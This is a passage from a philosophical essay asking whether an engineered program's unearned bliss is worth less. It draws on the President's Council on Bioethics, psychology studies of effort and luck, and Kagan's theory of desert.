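The best-known statement of this unease is in *Beyond Therapy* (2003), in which the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US president, considered drugs that might one day give healthy people lasting contentment. With such a drug, a person's happiness would no longer depend on anything she did or experienced. The Council asked why anyone would bother to discipline her passions or cultivate her virtues if a pill could supply the feeling directly, and it doubted that this feeling would be more than a "simulacrum" of happiness. It compared people who took such a drug to those who win by cheating or gain love by deceit, who it said seldom stop longing for the real thing. The Council argued that even people who would commit fraud to become happy want the happiness itself to be real.

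One of the Council's reasons was that our identities form through the ups and downs of ordinary life, so moods disconnected from them would weaken our sense of who we are. The Council thought that we hesitate to call a cheerful person with Alzheimer's disease happy because he is no longer altogether there as himself. Its other reason was that feelings should be truthful, with sorrow reflecting real losses and joy reflecting the activities and attachments that make a life go well. The Council did not oppose mood-altering drugs in general. It expected them to greatly help people with chronic depression, because they could repair the ability to feel what a situation calls for.

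Little of this applies to a newly started program. It has no earlier identity to lose, and it is not neglecting friends or avoiding grief. Its happiness isn't fraudulent either, unless the engineer also makes it believe something false, such as that it has won a race. The idea that joy should be a response to something worth being joyful about does still apply, but a person can meet that condition without earning anything. A father who is overjoyed that his daughter has recovered from an illness may have done nothing to help her recover, and his joy is still completely fitting. The most persuasive version of the Council's complaint is therefore about what pleasure responds to, and having earned something is only one possible reason to be pleased.

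A commentary on the report in The New Atlantis came closer to the idea of desert when it described modern people as using psychotherapy "to feel good without having to be good". This makes feeling good sound like a reward they haven't earned. The phrase is a fair criticism of a man who could have become kinder but took a pill instead. It is harder to apply to a program in its first second, which hasn't had a chance to be good.

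Three decades earlier, the psychiatrist Gerald Klerman had named the general attitude in *Psychotropic hedonism vs pharmacological Calvinism* (Klerman, 1972). A pharmacological Calvinist suspects that a drug that makes people feel good must be morally bad. Klerman was writing when effective drugs had begun to move psychiatric care out of hospitals and more people were seeking help with their mental health. His label is unkind, but the suspicion has often been sensible. Pleasure from drink or drugs tends to bring dependence and neglect, so a person who distrusted all easy pleasure would have avoided a good deal of harm. But she would still feel that distrust when we stipulate that there is no harm, as we have for the program.

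### Mark and Justin at the widget factory

Psychologists have found a related attitude to work. In *The Valorization of Effort*, Celniker asked people to read about two workers who did the same amount of work, one with great effort and one with little. Participants judged the high-effort worker more moral, even after Celniker controlled for how warm, competent and productive each worker seemed. In the second of two experiments, they were also willing to pay that worker about $1,000 a year more. Neither participants' politics nor their scores on a Protestant work ethic scale affected the results, so the attitude does not seem to be confined to Klerman's Calvinists.

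*The Moralization of Effort* (Celniker, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) extended this to eight studies with 5,502 participants, on paid work, personal fitness and charitable fundraising. Participants admired effort and rewarded it with money even when it didn't improve the quantity or quality of the result, and the pattern was similar in South Korea and France. The researchers think people treat effort as a sign of who would make a good partner. Someone who persists with a hard task probably won't desert a colleague when things go badly, so it can be "deeply rational" to value her effort even when it is useless.

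*Is it Worth the Hustle?*, Tissot and Roth's replication in Germany and Mexico, describes two men, Mark and Justin, who make the same widgets in the same factory. Each makes about six an hour, worth $23.04 in total, and 96% of them work flawlessly. Both men work as fast as they can, but the job is hard for Mark and easy for Justin. Tissot and Roth recruited 973 people in the summer of 2024 and analyzed answers from 682, excluding, among others, anyone who did not see Mark as making more effort.

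| Average judgment | Mark (high effort) | Justin (low effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Core goodness, on a 7-point scale | 5.23 | 4.95 |
| Commitment to values, on a 7-point scale | 5.72 | 5.48 |
| Competence, on a 7-point scale | 5.23 | 6.12 |
| Deserved hourly pay, Germany (euros) | 14.02 | 13.95 |
| Deserved hourly pay, Mexico (pesos) | 65.81 | 66.84 |

The moral judgments went in the same direction as in the original study, although the effects were mostly smaller. For core goodness, the difference was 0.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 before. The judgments of pay did not replicate. German participants did not reliably distinguish between the two men, and Mexican participants thought Justin deserved slightly more. Celniker, who reviewed the replication, called the pay findings "a little perplexing" in comments that appear with Fillon's (2025) *Are people who exert more effort in a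 task seen as more moral?*.

Pay is the most relevant line of the table for a theory of desert because it concerns what someone should receive. These participants thought Mark was the better man but did not conclude that he should be paid more. If that result is sound, people can admire effort without wanting to adjust rewards for it.

The moral ratings have a different limitation, because comparing the two men cannot show whether Mark's effort raised his rating or Justin's easy job lowered Justin's. Justin scored 4.95 on a scale whose midpoint is 4, so participants did not hold his easy job against him. The intuition about bliss has the same limitation. Someone who thinks a saint's earned pleasure is better than the program's may be giving the saint a bonus, as the multiplier view does, while still counting the program's 100 units in full.

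The partner-choice explanation also gives us some reason to distrust the intuition in the program's case. We look for signs of effort when we don't know what someone is like, but we already know that the program has done no wrong, and nobody is choosing it as a colleague. We should not rely too heavily on this argument, since sympathy for people in pain may also have helped our ancestors cooperate, and nobody concludes from this that pain doesn't matter.

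### Talent, luck and wickedness

The program's pleasure is a gift, so studies of unearned advantages may be a better guide than studies of effort. In *Is Desert in the Details?*, Freiman and Nichols say that philosophers resist desert largely because they think nobody can deserve what comes from brute luck. To see whether other people agree, they asked some participants an abstract question about unearned genetic advantages and told others about two jazz singers, Amy and Beth. Beth has the better voice solely because of her genes, so she attracts bigger audiences and earns more. According to Knowledge Problem's *Fairness Reasoning in the Abstract and the Concrete*, participants who got the abstract question said the higher earnings were unfair, while those who read about Beth said hers were fair.

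A follow-up, *The lottery of life and moral desert* (2016), offered preliminary evidence that people worry less about natural luck than philosophers had supposed. People worried instead about inequalities that come from social luck, such as having rich parents. It isn't obvious which kind of luck the program has. Its pleasure is part of how it is made, like Beth's voice, but somebody also decided to give it that pleasure, as a parent decides to leave a child money.

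People's stated respect for effort is also an unreliable guide to what they prefer. Tsay and Banaji (2011) told professional musicians about two equally accomplished pianists, a "natural" who had shown early signs of high innate ability and a "striver" who had shown early motivation and perseverance. The musicians said they valued training above innate ability but favoured the natural. Scientific American reports that Tsay later found the same bias in judgments of entrepreneurs. In one experiment, an entrepreneur described as a striver needed an extra $39,000 of capital, an IQ 28 points higher or another four and a half years of leadership experience to offset the bias. These participants were assessing talent and promise rather than desert. Even so, it would be risky to infer from people's praise of hard work that they think less of what comes without it.

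In *True Happiness* (2017), which comes closer to the subject of pleasure, Jonathan Phillips, Joshua Knobe and colleagues found that people are less willing to call someone happy if she lives immorally, even when she feels good and is satisfied with her life. The effect appeared even among academics who study happiness. It may show only that the word "happy" implies some moral approval, in which case it tells us little about how much her pleasure is worth. The finding is also about people who live immorally, so it gives no reason to expect that people would refuse to call a contented baby happy, or a program that has harmed nobody.

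None of these experiments asked how good it is that someone feels pleasure, or described an artificial recipient. A more direct test would describe a hard worker, an idle innocent and a criminal who each feel 100 units of pleasure, and ask participants whether it would be better, worse or neither if that person felt nothing instead. The answers would separate a bonus for earning pleasure from a discount for not earning it.

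Even that experiment could not settle what unearned pleasure is worth. Veatch (1977), writing about drugs, calls it a category mistake to expect research to show what we ought to do. Pharmacologists can find out what a drug does to the body, but not whether the effect is good. Similarly, a survey can establish that most people would discount the program's bliss, but not whether they would be right. Surveys can still undermine an argument that relies on what everybody thinks. Ross, for example, supported his comparison of two universes by predicting that very few people would hesitate over it. If opinion about unearned advantages reverses when the question includes a singer's name, a philosopher can't safely treat either answer as the common view.

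### Whether the loss is the program's or the world's

A hedonist can accept that the unease is reasonable but reply, as Feldman does, that desert lowers the value of the world but not the program's welfare. She can then respect the intuition without claiming that a happy being is badly off.

However, the unease often seems to be about the recipient. The Council's question was whether drugs would make people truly happy. A mother who learned that her son would spend his life in a pleasant stupor would grieve for him, and it would not comfort her to hear that this made the world worse but not his life. The hedonist can point out that the son would lose his friends, his work and perhaps his children. But a plain hedonist values these only for the pleasure they bring and the pain they prevent, and we can suppose that the stupor is more pleasant than all of them together. The hedonist then has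 to say either that the mother's grief is a mistake or that she sensibly doesn't believe a stupor could be that good.

The program is an easier case for her because it gives up nothing. Suppose the engineer could reduce its pleasure from 100 units to 50 without changing anything else. It is hard to imagine anyone recommending this for the program's own sake. The reason for doing it would have to be that it improved the world in some way, and the engineer could reasonably ask who or what had benefited.

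A hedonist who replies that desert lowers the value of the world, but not welfare, keeps hedonism as her theory of welfare but gives it up as her theory of what makes the world good. Feldman was content with that. Someone who wants to count the program's 100 units of pleasure as 100 both for welfare and for the value of the world has to challenge the unease about unearned pleasure itself.

### Sunshine and good temper

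She might begin by pointing out how much human pleasure is unearned. Bramble, in *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*, suggests that at any moment our experience is subtly pleasant in hundreds or even thousands of ways, most of which we never notice. His examples include a light breeze on the cheek, a patch of sun on the arm as the clouds part, the tone of a loved one's voice and the feeling of a clear head. He quotes a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had never thought about his sense of smell until he lost it, and then found that life had lost much of its savour. Nobody earns a sense of smell or a cheerful temperament, though such a temperament may do more for a person's happiness than anything they achieve.

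Suppose that 20 of a woman's 100 units of pleasure come from things she worked for and 80 from her health, her temperament and the weather. If each unearned unit counts for half, her pleasure is worth 60 to the world and the program's is worth 50. A discount meant for artificial bliss has removed 40% of the value of an ordinary happy life. Most people who distrust the program's bliss would not accept this about the woman.

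One could resist the comparison because her pleasures belong to a life in which she does things. She feels the sun while walking to work, and her good temper helps her to be patient with her children, whereas the program has only the pleasure. This difference is real, but it may not affect what the pleasure is worth. A patient who can no longer leave her bed does nothing as she enjoys the sun through the window, and her pleasure seems at least as valuable as the walker's. If activity matters, it is more plausible that it adds a good of its own than that its absence makes the pleasure less valuable.

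Parents arrange many pleasures for small children, who have done nothing to earn them. They may plan every part of a birthday party, and the planning doesn't make the child's delight worth less. This is a reason to doubt another possible objection, that the program's bliss is worth less because an engineer arranged it, whereas nobody arranged the weather for the woman.

A third answer appeals to Feldman's default. If every person starts out deserving 100 units, the woman's sunshine is part of what she deserves, although she did not earn it. If the program is also a person, its pleasure isn't discounted either. If the program isn't a person, the defender of the discount still has to explain why a dog asleep in the sun doesn't trouble us.

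A better defense of the discount appeals to quantity. A patch of sunshine gives a small pleasure, while the program gets 100 units at once. On the illustrative penalty used earlier, one hundredth of the square of the surplus, 5 unearned units lose only 0.25 units of value, while the program's 100 lose all of their value. A fit theorist can therefore discount the program's pleasure heavily and leave sunshine almost untouched. But small pleasures add up over a lifetime. If a woman otherwise gets exactly what she deserves, and her cheerful nature gives her 2 extra units a year for fifty years, her surplus is also 100, and her extra pleasure adds nothing to the value of the world. The theorist could avoid this result by assessing each moment separately, but then an engineer could avoid the penalty by giving the program its pleasure slowly.

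### Comparison with people who have less

The unease might also come from comparing the program with other people. In the parable of the workers in the vineyard, the owner pays the men he hired late in the afternoon as much as the men who have worked since dawn. The early workers complain, although they received what they agreed to and would have had no complaint if the others had never turned up. Likewise, people who hear about the blissful program may think of nurses and carers who work hard for much less happiness.

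Philosophers call this comparative desert, which concerns how well one individual is doing, relative to what she deserves, compared with another. The peaks on Kagan's graphs show noncomparative desert, which concerns how well each individual's pleasure matches what she deserves. Kagan looks for a way to measure comparative desert in *The Geometry of Desert* (2012).

The traditional measure is a ratio, so someone twice as virtuous should be twice as happy. Kagan objects that if the less virtuous person is unavoidably suffering 10 units of pain, the ratio seems to require the more virtuous person to suffer 20. The ratio also fails when someone deserves zero, because if a person with no virtue has no happiness, it seems to be satisfied whether a virtuous person has 10 units of happiness or a million. A program that deserves zero would raise this problem whenever we compared it with anyone.

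Kagan's alternative is the Y gap, the vertical distance on his graphs between a person's position and the top of her own mountain, measured in value from the standpoint of desert. Comparative desert is satisfied when everyone has the same gap in the same direction, so that all have too much or all have too little. On the slopes we used earlier, each surplus unit lowers this value by 0.5 for the program and 0.2 for a saint. If the program deserves zero and has 100 units, its gap is 50. A saint who deserves 100 units and has exactly 100 has no gap, so she is comparatively worse treated, like the men who worked since dawn. She would need another 250 units to match the program's gap.

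That seems a better response to the unease than taking pleasure away from the program, but a much worse change can also count as an improvement on this measure. Suppose the saint can have only 90 units, which leaves her 10 short, and each missing unit counts as 1 for either of them. For the program to fall short by the same amount, it would have to suffer 10 units of pain. Kagan can object to this on the grounds of noncomparative desert and the badness of pain. Still, it is hard to see how an innocent being's pain would improve matters even in one respect.

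The measure also needs a desert level for both parties. If desert doesn't apply to the program, its graph has no peak and so no Y gap, and the saint can't complain on this basis that it is doing better than she is. She might have a complaint about equality, or about an engineer who gave the program resources that could have helped her.

We can test whether comparison explains the unease by imagining a world that contains only the program and its 100 units of pleasure. Nobody in it has less than they deserve or worked harder for a smaller reward, and the Y gap doesn't apply because there is nobody to compare with the program. If the unease depended entirely on comparison, it should disappear in this world.

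People who find the lone program's world bleak may be comparing it with a world full of friendship, music and discovery, which a hedonist can also prefer if it contains more pleasure. Or they may be imagining how lonely they would be there, although the program isn't lonely. A fairer comparison is with the same world with less pleasure. Under the illustrative penalty, the program's life is worth 25 if it has 50 units of pleasure and nothing if it has 100, so the world would improve if the program lost half its bliss. Few people who pictured that change would welcome it.

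A defender of the fit view can answer that intuitions about nearly empty worlds are faint, and that we shouldn't expect to feel every real loss of value. But these intuitions aren't always faint. If we replace the program with a torturer who has outlived all his victims and spends his last years in bliss, many people still think this is worse than if he felt nothing, although there is nobody left to compare him with. His pleasure still troubles them because of what he did, and the lone program has done nothing that could trouble them in the same way.
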